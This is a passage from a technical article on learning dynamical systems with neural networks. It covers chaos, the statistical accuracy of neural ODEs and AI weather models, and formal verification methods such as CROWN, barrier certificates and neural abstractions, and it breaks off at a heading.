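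*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories settle into, such as a single stable state or a repeating cycle, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. If the model lacks one of the true system's attractors, its error in long-run statistics over the missing basin is proportional to that basin's volume. More data from the other basins doesn't reduce this error.

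A related problem arises when the system itself changes. For example, if c in x − x³ − c slowly rises past 0.385, the system crosses a tipping point and the upper stable state disappears. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) calls prediction beyond the regimes in the training data "essentially unresolved". It traces the failures of earlier models to three mismatches between the structure those models assume and the typical properties of physical systems. It reports that models with these mismatches corrected predict new regimes accurately without retraining, including across tipping points. The evidence is experimental, and the extrapolation depends on the corrected assumptions being right for the system being modeled.

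### Chaos

So far every trajectory has settled down, so "the long run" has meant a single final state. Many systems never settle. The standard example is the Lorenz system, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Its trajectories stay in a limited region, where they circle one of two centres and switch between them irregularly, without ever repeating. Two trajectories that start very close together soon switch at different times.

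A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate. If a very small gap between two trajectories changes from g(0) to g(t), the exponent is the value that

(1/t) × ln( g(t)/g(0) )

approaches over a long time. Trajectories of x − x³ that tend to 1 have an exponent of −2, the slope at that state, so gaps between them shrink like e^(−2t). A system has one exponent for each state variable, because gaps in different directions can grow or shrink at different rates. The Lorenz system's exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The positive one makes the system chaotic, the zero belongs to gaps along the direction of motion, and the large negative one means that the flow pulls nearby states very quickly onto the attractor.

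With an exponent of 0.9, a small error grows roughly like e^(0.9t). Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore extends a forecast by only ln(1000)/0.9, or about 7.7 units of time. Another thousandfold reduction adds the same amount. Berry and Das prove that, under some technical conditions, when a learned model forecasts step by step, its error is at most roughly proportional to its fitting error times an exponential of this kind.

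They also compared two ways of forecasting the Lorenz system. One applies a one-step model repeatedly, and the other trains a separate model for each future time. For a signal scaled to have a root-mean-square size of 1, the error of the step-by-step forecasts eventually settled around √2, while the error of the direct forecasts settled at 1. The step-by-step error settles around √2 because the forecasts stay realistic but become unrelated to the true state, and two unrelated signals of size 1 and average 0 have a root-mean-square difference of √2. A direct model learns to predict the average when it can't predict anything better, so its error is the size of the signal.

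By this measure, a forecast that always gives the average beats a model with perfectly realistic behaviour, even though the real system may rarely be near its average. Long-run statistics are a fairer test at long horizons. Almost all trajectories of the Lorenz system spend the same share of their time in any given part of the attractor, so they have the same long-run averages. The physical measure is the distribution that describes these shares, and a good model should reproduce it even though its individual trajectories become inaccurate.

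### An accurate model with the wrong statistics

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, tested whether ordinary training achieves this. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points along a Lorenz trajectory, 0.01 units of time apart, and tested them on 8,000 more. A plain fully connected network trained on mean squared error predicted the rates of change with an average relative error below 5%, which made it a good model by the usual standards.

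But the model's trajectory looked quite different from almost every true one. Park and colleagues measured the difference between the model's long-run distribution and the true one by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance you would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. The distance was 18.97, on an attractor only about 40 units wide in x. The model's average state was off by about 15.

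They then trained the network to match the derivatives of the one-step map as well as its values. The distance fell to 0.68. Two other architectures also improved:

| Network | Distance between distributions: values only | With derivatives | Error in exponents: values only | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| ResNet | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
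| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The ResNet did fairly well on the distribution even when trained without derivatives, though its exponents were still badly wrong. Plain training therefore doesn't always ruin the statistics.

Nearly all the error in the fully connected network's exponents comes from the negative one, which was −4.82 instead of −14.52. The positive exponent was 0.87, close to the true 0.9, so checking how fast errors grow would not have revealed the fault. It is easy to confirm from the sum of the exponents, which is the average rate at which the flow expands or shrinks volumes. For the Lorenz equations, that rate is −(10 + 1 + 8/3), or about −13.7, at every state. The exponents add up to −3.9 for the model trained on values alone and −13.7 for the model trained with derivatives.

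A likely reason is that the attractor has zero volume, so readings taken on it give plenty of information about motion along it but very little about how quickly the flow pulls in states from outside. This can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues found that adding readings from trajectories still approaching the attractor didn't fix the statistics.

Training with derivatives also gave better results on a harder system, a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with 127 variables. The best model trained this way got more than half of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, while the best model trained on values alone got two right.

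An engineer who has only measurements has no derivatives to train on, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them can take a lot of computation in large systems. Training on several steps at once is a partial substitute, because how an error changes from one step to the next depends on the derivatives. When Park and colleagues trained the fully connected network on 50 steps at a time, the distance between the distributions fell to 1.42 and the negative exponent improved to −9.88. But the exponent stopped improving at about 40 steps, and training became less stable.

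### Shadowing

It may seem surprising that a model of a chaotic system can have the right statistics at all, since its trajectories soon part from the true ones. The explanation is shadowing, which is easiest to see in the doubling map. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. (The numbers 0 and 1 count as the same state.)

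Suppose a model makes an error eₖ of at most 0.001 at step k. From the same starting state, the gap between the model and the system can double at every step as well as picking up a new error, so after nine steps the forecast may be worthless. But now start the true system from a slightly different state, namely the model's starting state plus

e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

Doubling this gap gives e₀ + e₁/2 + e₂/4 + …. The model's error at that step is e₀, so the remaining gap is e₁/2 + e₂/4 + …, which has the same form as before and never exceeds 0.001. A true trajectory from a neighbouring state therefore stays within 0.001 of the model's trajectory forever, even though the model's trajectory is useless as a forecast from its own starting state. Directions in which the system contracts cause no difficulty because old errors in those directions fade.

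But the true trajectory that follows the model may be very unusual. For example, a model could equal the doubling map except within 0.001 of 0, where it is 0 for states within 0.0005 of 0 and then rises steeply to rejoin the true map. Its uniform error is 0.001. Almost every trajectory of the model eventually lands in the flat part and then stays at 0, so its long-run average is 0. The true trajectory that follows it also ends up at 0, as the shadowing argument requires, but almost all true trajectories never settle at 0 and have a long-run average of 1/2.

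This model's values are accurate everywhere, but its slope at 0 is 0 instead of 2. Matching the slopes as well as the values rules out this kind of trap, so Park and colleagues require both in their theorem. They prove that if a model's values and derivatives are accurate at every step along its own trajectories, with high probability, then a true trajectory shadows each of the model's trajectories. If these true trajectories are also typical, the model's long-run distribution is close to the physical measure.

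Their proof applies to uniformly hyperbolic systems. At every state on such a system's attractor, small gaps split into a part that stretches and a part that shrinks, at rates that never fall below a fixed minimum. The doubling map, which only stretches gaps, is the simplest case. Few realistic systems are known to satisfy this condition. The Lorenz system doesn't, because its attractor contains a resting state where the uniform split breaks down, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment that motivated it. Park and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough, since they need shadowing only for a limited time and with high probability, but they haven't proved it.

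Even for uniformly hyperbolic systems, guarantees of long-run accuracy based on shadowing assume that the shadowing trajectories are typical, which can be false. For example, a network trained on the "plucked" tent map, one of a family of one-dimensional maps with a peak in the middle, fitted both the map's values and its slopes well, but the network's Lyapunov exponent was 0.50 when the true one was 0.32. The guarantees also assume that the model is accurate at every state it visits, which neither the training loss nor an ordinary test establishes.

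### Limits on reconstructing a system from measurements

All these results assume that the engineer can measure the full state. Often only one or two quantities can be measured, such as x in the Lorenz system. Engineers then usually use several past readings as the state. A theorem that Berry and Das take from earlier work shows that, for a typical measured quantity, enough past readings determine the true state on the attractor.

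This creates a new source of instability, which we can see by using more readings than necessary. Let F be the true one-step map of a system with one variable, and suppose the model predicts the next reading from the last two:

next = F(x(k)) + a × [x(k) − F(x(k−1))].

In any noise-free recording, x(k) equals F(x(k−1)), so the bracket is zero and the model fits perfectly whatever the value of a. But once the model runs on its own predictions, any small error makes the bracket nonzero, and each step multiplies it by a. If a = 2, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place grows to about 1 within 53 steps. The recording can't rule out such a value of a, because every pair of consecutive readings in it makes the bracket zero.

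Berry and Das show that the same thing happens in general. The reconstructed system has all the Lyapunov exponents of the true one, plus extra ones for the extra variables. The extra exponents depend on how the model behaves just off the attractor, where there are no data, and some may be positive. The largest exponent of the reconstruction is never smaller than the true one, and they derive an upper limit on how much larger it has to be. When the model uses past readings as its variables, this limit is always above ln 2 per step, even under favourable conditions, so it does not rule out errors that double at every step. They know of no method that learns the rule and also keeps the largest exponent close to the true one. In their own experiments, step-by-step forecasts from reservoir computers, a common type of network, blew up.

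### Do AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect?

In the atmosphere, small-scale errors grow much faster than large ones and then spread to larger scales. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an error takes one day to spread from 100 to 200 kilometres, half a day from 50 to 100, a quarter of a day from 25 to 50, and so on. However small the error is at first, it will reach 200 kilometres within two days. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead a forecast can be accurate. The Lorenz system of 1963 has no such limit, because reducing the initial error can extend the forecast without limit.

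Physicists test a weather model for the butterfly effect by running it many times from almost identical starting states. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with physics-based ones in this way. In the physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models were also chaotic, but unrealistically so, because disturbances of every size grew at about the same exponential rate. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found the same in Pangu-Weather in 2023.

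They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the same kind of network trained to predict forwards. Predicting that far back should be practically impossible, because running a system backwards makes shrinking gaps between states grow. In the Lorenz system, for example, gaps that shrink like e^(−14.5t) would grow like e^(14.5t).

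Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both results to the training data, which leave out small scales, fast changes and some variables. To test this, they used a later Lorenz system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long time steps forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. When they trained the same kind of network on all the variables at the shortest time step, the butterfly effect appeared, but the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

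They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Disturbances in the one-hour network grew much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the one-hour network runs 24 times as often and so has more chances to add errors. The one-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its behaviour only "butterfly-like".

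These models make one forecast from each starting state. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four that produce a range of forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the European Centre's AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based solver with neural networks. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the spread of the physics-based ensemble and didn't catch up. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models struggle with rapid early growth, but at that scale only NeuralGCM-ENS is a good test of this, because the other three began with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had no room left to grow.

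Their results on energy are more informative. The three purely data-driven models had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale, but they didn't reproduce its transfer from small scales to large ones. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at small scales instead. NeuralGCM-ENS came closer to the right transfer but had too little energy at small scales. All these results come from one starting date in June 2021, so they might differ in other weather conditions.

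Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing butterfly effect is an advantage when forecasting large weather patterns a few days ahead, because the networks learn the average influence of small scales without their fast-growing errors. They expect it to do more harm in models of the climate over decades.

The obvious remedies haven't worked so far. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that NeuralGCM and Aurora, a model trained on many different datasets, both lack the effect. They suggest representing the missing scales through randomness and a memory of past states, using an existing mathematical framework from physics called the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. Randomness alone is not enough, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested already use it, and two of them may accumulate energy at small scales because their random noise has no spatial pattern.

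## What can be proved about the learned model by itself?

A trained network is a formula whose weights we know, so we can reason about its output at every state in a region at once. This can settle questions about the model that testing can't, although a property that holds for the model may not hold for the system.

An engineer might want to prove that the output of the 49-unit ReLU network for x − x³ is positive everywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If it is, every trajectory of the model that starts in that range will rise past 0.8, and the model can have no false resting state there, such as the one the hidden fault at 0.5 created.

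### Bounding the output over a box

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.8, then x − 0.5 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.3. Continuing like this through the network gives a range for the output. With several variables, the calculation starts from a box, which consists of one range per variable. The method is sound, meaning it never proves anything false, because the true output always lies inside the computed range. It takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

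The computed range is often far too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] when x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

The 49-unit network has the same problem, because its output is a sum of large terms that mostly cancel. For inputs from 0.2 to 0.8, the output lies between 0.19 and 0.38, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −6.6 and 7.1.

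Splitting the box helps because the terms have less room to vary independently in a smaller box. If the engineer cuts the range into 34 equal pieces, the lower bound is positive on every piece, which proves the property. This takes little computation with one variable, but with twelve, cutting every side in half just once gives 4,096 boxes.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how the output depends on x. The best-known version is CROWN, which dates from 2018. As Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, it computes weights and constants for which

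W₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

at every x in the box.

To get these, CROWN bounds each ReLU unit's output above and below with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u. If l is at least 0, the output is z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN then works backwards from the network's output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, until only the network's input x is left.

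For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the upper line for the first term minus the lower line for the second, with α = 1/2, is

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2.

The lower bound is −1/2 by the same argument. The range is half as wide as before but still not exact. If we split the box at 0, both terms are exactly 0 on the left half and x on the right half, so the difference is 0 on both. With interval arithmetic, cutting the right half into k pieces still leaves a range of [−1/k, 1/k] there, so no finite number of cuts makes it exact.

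Linear bounds do even better on the 49-unit network. Only 8 of its units switch on or off between 0.2 and 0.8, and the bounds on the other 41 are exact. All 8 have negative output weights, so the lower bound on the output uses their upper lines, which are exact at both ends of the box. This makes the lower bound a straight line from N(0.2) (about 0.192) to N(0.8) (about 0.285). A single pass therefore proves that the output is at least 0.19, which is the true minimum to two decimal places.

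Current tools combine linear bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. They bound the output over a box, stop if that settles the question, and otherwise split the problem and repeat on each part. They can split either the box or a single ReLU unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the α of each unit to tighten the bounds (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

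### Reachable sets over many steps

Most specifications concern trajectories, so engineers want the reachable set, which contains every state that a trajectory from a given starting set can visit within the horizon. For a model that works in steps, they can bound the output over the starting box, use the result as the next box, and repeat. But each later step starts from a set that is already too large.

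Suppose the model takes steps of 0.1, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1N(x(k)), and starts anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01. The true set of states shrinks by almost a fifth at every step and is about 0.009 wide after four steps. With interval arithmetic, the computed set grows about 3.5 times wider at every step. After four steps it is about 3 units wide and includes negative states, so it can't prove that the state stays positive. Linear bounds are exact here because no unit switches on or off in the set.

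With two or more variables, the shape of the set causes a further loss of precision. For example, suppose a rule turns the plane by 45 degrees at each step. An upright square must be √2 times as wide as a square turned by 45 degrees to contain it. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide.

Tools reduce this loss by using shapes that can tilt. A zonotope, the set of all points c + Gβ with every entry of β between −1 and 1, can turn with the flow. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. For a neural ODE, a tool can choose a trial interval for one short time step and insert the polynomial and interval into the integral form of the equation. If the resulting interval fits inside the trial interval, the true trajectories must lie within the bounds given by the polynomial and the trial interval.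 If it doesn't, the tool repeats the test with a larger trial interval.

Shen and Chou combine Taylor models with CROWN and pass the linear terms from one step to the next instead of reducing each set to a box. They measured how the looseness grows by comparing the volume of their sets with the volume that dense sampling found. For a learned step-by-step model of a quadrotor, the median ratio was 1.3 at the original horizon and 1.9 at five times that horizon. For a quadrotor under a neural controller in continuous time, it went from 1.9 to 18.6. Even that leaves out the 42% of trajectories whose computed sets became infinite. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. (Sampling misses some reachable states, so the ratios overstate the looseness somewhat.)

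### Proofs with no horizon

Computing sets step by step covers only a finite horizon. To prove that a property holds forever, engineers look for a function of the state that never increases, or never decreases, along trajectories.

A Lyapunov function proves stability. For a model dx/dt = N(x) with a resting state x*, it is a smooth function V for which

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region,
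- ∇V(x)·N(x) < 0 at every other state in the region.

The last expression is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, so V falls until the state approaches x*. This holds for every trajectory that starts where V is below some level c, provided that all such states lie well inside the region.

For the true system dx/dt = x − x³, the function V(x) = (x − 1)² is a Lyapunov function for the equilibrium at x = 1. Its rate of change along trajectories is 2(x − 1)(x − x³) = −2x(x + 1)(x − 1)², which is negative for every x between 0 and 2 except 1. So every trajectory that starts between 0 and 2 converges to 1.

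The same V fails for the 49-unit network. Its resting state is at about 0.998 instead of 1, and V rises along trajectories between those two values. The engineer can move the centre of V to the model's resting state, but the rate of change of V is zero there, so even slightly loose bounds can't prove that it is negative nearby. A common solution is to leave out a small neighbourhood and prove only that trajectories end up inside it. One of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe does this for a network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor in two dimensions. The tools must prove the Lyapunov condition on rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which exclude the centre.

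A barrier certificate proves safety. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, define it as a function B for which

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A trajectory that starts safe can become unsafe only by crossing B = 0 from below, which the third condition rules out. For the model, N replaces f. The earlier check that N(0.4) is positive used the barrier certificate B(x) = 0.4 − x. With more than one variable, B = 0 is a curve or surface instead of a single point, and the proof has to cover all of it.

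Engineers often use a second neural network as V or B. They usually train it on sampled states, then use a verifier to search the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If the verifier finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how they found it.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two stages. Their training loss uses bounds over whole sets of states instead of values at samples. For the unsafe states, for example, the loss is

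max(0, ε − lower bound of B over the unsafe set),

where ε is a small positive number. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and training has produced a proof. They tested this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training ten times on each from random starting weights. It succeeded every time, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs on two linear systems with six and eight variables, though on one nonlinear system it took 0.1 seconds where the new method took 19.

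The perfect record depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate comparison of three networks on three systems, the simplest network never succeeded on the hardest system, and the deepest network often failed on the easiest. The 13 systems also have known equations. A learned model could replace those equations, since the method needs only an enclosure of f over each small set, but how well the method would then work is an open question.

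Kranzlmüller and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem as a reason neural networks suit this task. The uniform version of the theorem is not quite enough, because the third condition depends on the slope of B as well as its value. But relying on the theorem does no harm here, because a loss of zero proves that training found a valid certificate, so nobody has to take that on trust.

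### Models that are stable by construction

An engineer can also build the property into the model. Kolter and Manek (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train a Lyapunov function V together with an ordinary network M and define the model as

N(x) = M(x) − ∇V(x) × ReLU( ∇V(x)·M(x) + aV(x) ) / ‖∇V(x)‖²,

where a is a positive constant. If M already makes V fall fast enough, the ReLU is zero and the model equals M. Otherwise, the correction removes just enough of the motion to make V fall at the rate aV. The form of V ensures that it has a single minimum, so every trajectory of the model tends to that state, whatever the weights are.

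The guarantee takes no effort to check, but it can force the model to be wrong. In the worked example, with V(x) = (x − 1)² and a = 0.1, suppose M is exactly right at x = −0.5, where the rate is −0.375 and the state moves towards −1. The correction changes this rate to +0.075, so the model moves towards 1. The corrected model is provably stable, but from every starting state below 0 it ends up at 1 instead of −1.

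A looser form is dx/dt = −∇W(x), where the network W defines a landscape and the state always moves downhill. The landscape can have several valleys, so this form suits the worked example. But a state that always moves downhill can't return to where it started, so the form can't represent a system with a repeating cycle. The engineer therefore has to know what kind of long-run behaviour the system has before choosing the form.

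### Why no method always works

Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. More precisely, this is the difficulty of deciding whether a box contains an input that violates a specification. To see why, we can turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Represent true by 1 and false by 0. The unit

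ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these units, one for each clause. It equals 1 only if the values satisfy every clause.

The inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, so the second output adds up

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2)

for all the variables. Each of these terms is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and no known algorithm does that. One hidden layer is enough to make the problem this hard.

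Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. The organisers already knew the answers, so they used the puzzles to catch bugs in the verifiers.

Verification is harder when trajectories run for an unlimited time. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, describe the formal verification of continuous-time systems as "unsolvable in general". Some dynamical systems can imitate any computer program, using their state as memory. A method that could always decide whether a trajectory ever enters an unsafe set could therefore decide whether a program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same problem arises for learned models, because Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks of a fixed size can also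 imitate any program, assuming exact arithmetic.

Neither result rules out a proof for a particular model. A ReLU model run for a fixed number of steps is itself a larger ReLU network, so an exact answer is always possible in principle. Over an unlimited horizon, finding a barrier certificate proves that the model never reaches an unsafe state. But any sound tool will sometimes run out of time or return an inconclusive result.

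### Accurate networks that are easy to bound

The 49-unit network is accurate, but interval arithmetic handles it badly. One might wonder whether some accurate networks are also easy to bound. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that they exist, in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*:

For every continuous function f on a compact region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the region, applying interval arithmetic to the network gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the minimum and maximum of f over B.

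If B is a single point, this is the classical theorem. The new part is that the bounding method that takes the least computation gives nearly exact bounds on every box, without splitting the box.

The proof cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal layers. For x − x³ between −2 and 2, the values run from −6 to 6, so layers 0.01 high give 1,200 of them. Each layer gets its own small part of the network, with an output between 0 and 1. Over any box where f stays above the layer, interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for this part, and over any box where f stays below, exactly 0. A part that does this can be as simple as

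ReLU( 1 − ReLU(x − b)/w ),

which is exactly 1 on any box to the left of b and exactly 0 on any box to the right of b + w. The whole network adds up the outputs, multiplies the sum by 0.01 and subtracts 6. Only the layers that f passes through within the box leave any doubt, so the range is too wide by at most 0.01 at each end. Over the box from 0.2 to 0.8, one pass of interval arithmetic then gives the right answer to within 0.01, whereas the 49-unit network needed 34 boxes just to show that the output is positive. But this network needs more than 2,400 hidden units.

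This theorem comes closer than the classical one to the guarantee an engineer wants, but it still only establishes that such a network exists. Building the network requires knowing f, and the theorem doesn't cover training on samples. Zi Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) extended it to most common activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. They also proved that constructing such networks is computationally hard, even given an accurate network to start from.

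Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which allows an error of δ and lets the network depend on δ. Mirman et al. also found sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify with robustness that interval arithmetic can prove. The layered network above avoids this restriction because it has a second hidden layer.

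Linear bounds can also be inexact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) shows that for some simple functions of several variables, no ReLU network that computes them can be bounded exactly by any method that relaxes each unit separately. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes gets around this, but leaves more boxes to check.

Even so, an engineer can do more here than with the classical theorem. How tightly a tool can bound a trained network depends on the network alone, so training can aim for tight bounds directly, whereas nobody can measure the network's distance from an unknown f at every state. Shen and Chou train with the usual prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the total width of the computed reachable sets. Their models predicted only slightly less well than ordinary ones and had much tighter reachable sets.

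### What current tools can handle

The international competition for neural network verifiers shows how large a network people now try to verify. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools in the sixth edition, held in July 2025. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) set the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

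The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, though the tools didn't necessarily solve that task. The tasks closest to this subject used much smaller networks. The learned quadrotor model with its controller and Lyapunov function had about 275 weights and six inputs, and another set of tasks on certificates for control systems used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights.

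In that competition, the tools check a network's output for a set of inputs. A separate event covers networks in a feedback loop, where the tools have to follow the reachable set over time. Sasaki and colleagues report its 2026 results, on neural controllers for machines with known equations. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Three of the four tools gave these results on some of the tasks:

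| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead for 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Steer past an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Steer past an obstacle, robust training | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to the right height within 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

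The two obstacle tasks differ only in how the controller was trained. For CORA, robust training made the proof about 180 times faster, which supports training networks to be easy to bound.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables. In the docking task, simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the nonlinear speed limit in the specification. A failed proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

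Larger problems are possible when the structure is favourable. Shen and Chou bounded 100 steps of a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in about 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from sampling. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range for the hand's vertical position was about twice as wide as the sampled one, and splitting into 512 parts reduced that ratio to 1.4.

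Those two tests measured the method's speed and tightness. The learned models in that work were for smaller tasks, flying one quadrotor and pushing a T-shaped object. During the pushing task, a planner on a real robot arm recomputed the model's reachable sets about ten times a second.

### Proofs use real numbers, computers use rounded ones

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds almost every intermediate result. As a result, the verifier may round its own bounds the wrong way, and the network may behave differently in use than in the proof.

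The two-unit tanh network for x − x³ is an extreme example, because its output at x = 2 is a small difference between two numbers near 12,800. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so the rounding error is small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI hardware, they are 64 apart. The computed difference can then only be a multiple of 64, so the proved error bound of 0.01 no longer holds.

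Rounding errors in well-behaved networks are far smaller, but they can still invalidate a proof with a narrow margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched systematically for inputs where rounding breaks an exact verifier's guarantees, and found some. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, some tools' counterexamples listed outputs that differed from those the organisers computed by running the network. The organisers ignored the listed outputs and used their own to judge the inputs.

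A verifier can keep rounding errors in its own calculation from invalidating its bounds by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT computes bounds that account for rounding. To cover the network in use, the proof also has to leave a margin for the largest rounding error of the hardware that will run the network.

A proof about a neural ODE also may not hold for its simulation, because a computer takes finite steps and can't follow a continuous trajectory exactly. The simplest solver, Euler's method, adds the step length times the current rate to the current state. For dx/dt = x − x³ and a step of 0.5, its first step goes from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1. The rate there is zero, so the simulation stays at −1, while the exact solution approaches the other stable state, 1. An engineer who plans to use the simulation therefore has to verify the stepped version of the model.

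## How can a proof about the model be carried over to the system?

A proof about a trained network N holds for the real system only if the engineer also knows how far N can be from f. Suppose somebody has proved that the error is at most ε at every state in a region. The engineer can then allow for every possible error of that size and check whether the property still holds. Abate and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 and call the result a neural abstraction. It consists of the network and the proved bound, read together as

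dx/dt = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε.

The disturbance d can take any value within the bound and change from moment to moment. A single starting state therefore has many possible trajectories, one for each way d can vary over time. If the system has several state variables, ε limits the error in each component of the rate of change.

### Why safety carries over

Take any trajectory x(t) of the real system that stays in the region, and at each moment let

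d(t) = f(x(t)) − N(x(t)).

The system's trajectory x(t) changes at the rate f(x(t)), which equals N(x(t)) + d(t). The size of d(t) is at most ε, because x(t) stays in the region where the bound holds. Therefore x(t) is also a trajectory of the abstraction.

So if no trajectory of the abstraction gets from the starting set to an unsafe state, no trajectory of the system that stays inside the region does either. The proof doesn't use a Lipschitz constant or a time horizon, or depend on how the network was trained. The same argument works for discrete-time models of the form x(k+1) = N(x(k)) + d.

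The converse fails because the abstraction also has trajectories that the system doesn't have. If one of the abstraction's trajectories reaches an unsafe state, the system may still be safe. The method is therefore sound but can fail to prove a true property.

For the same reason, only claims about all trajectories carry over, such as "every trajectory reaches the target within 10 seconds". The claim "some trajectory stays near this state forever" doesn't carry over.

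### The worked example

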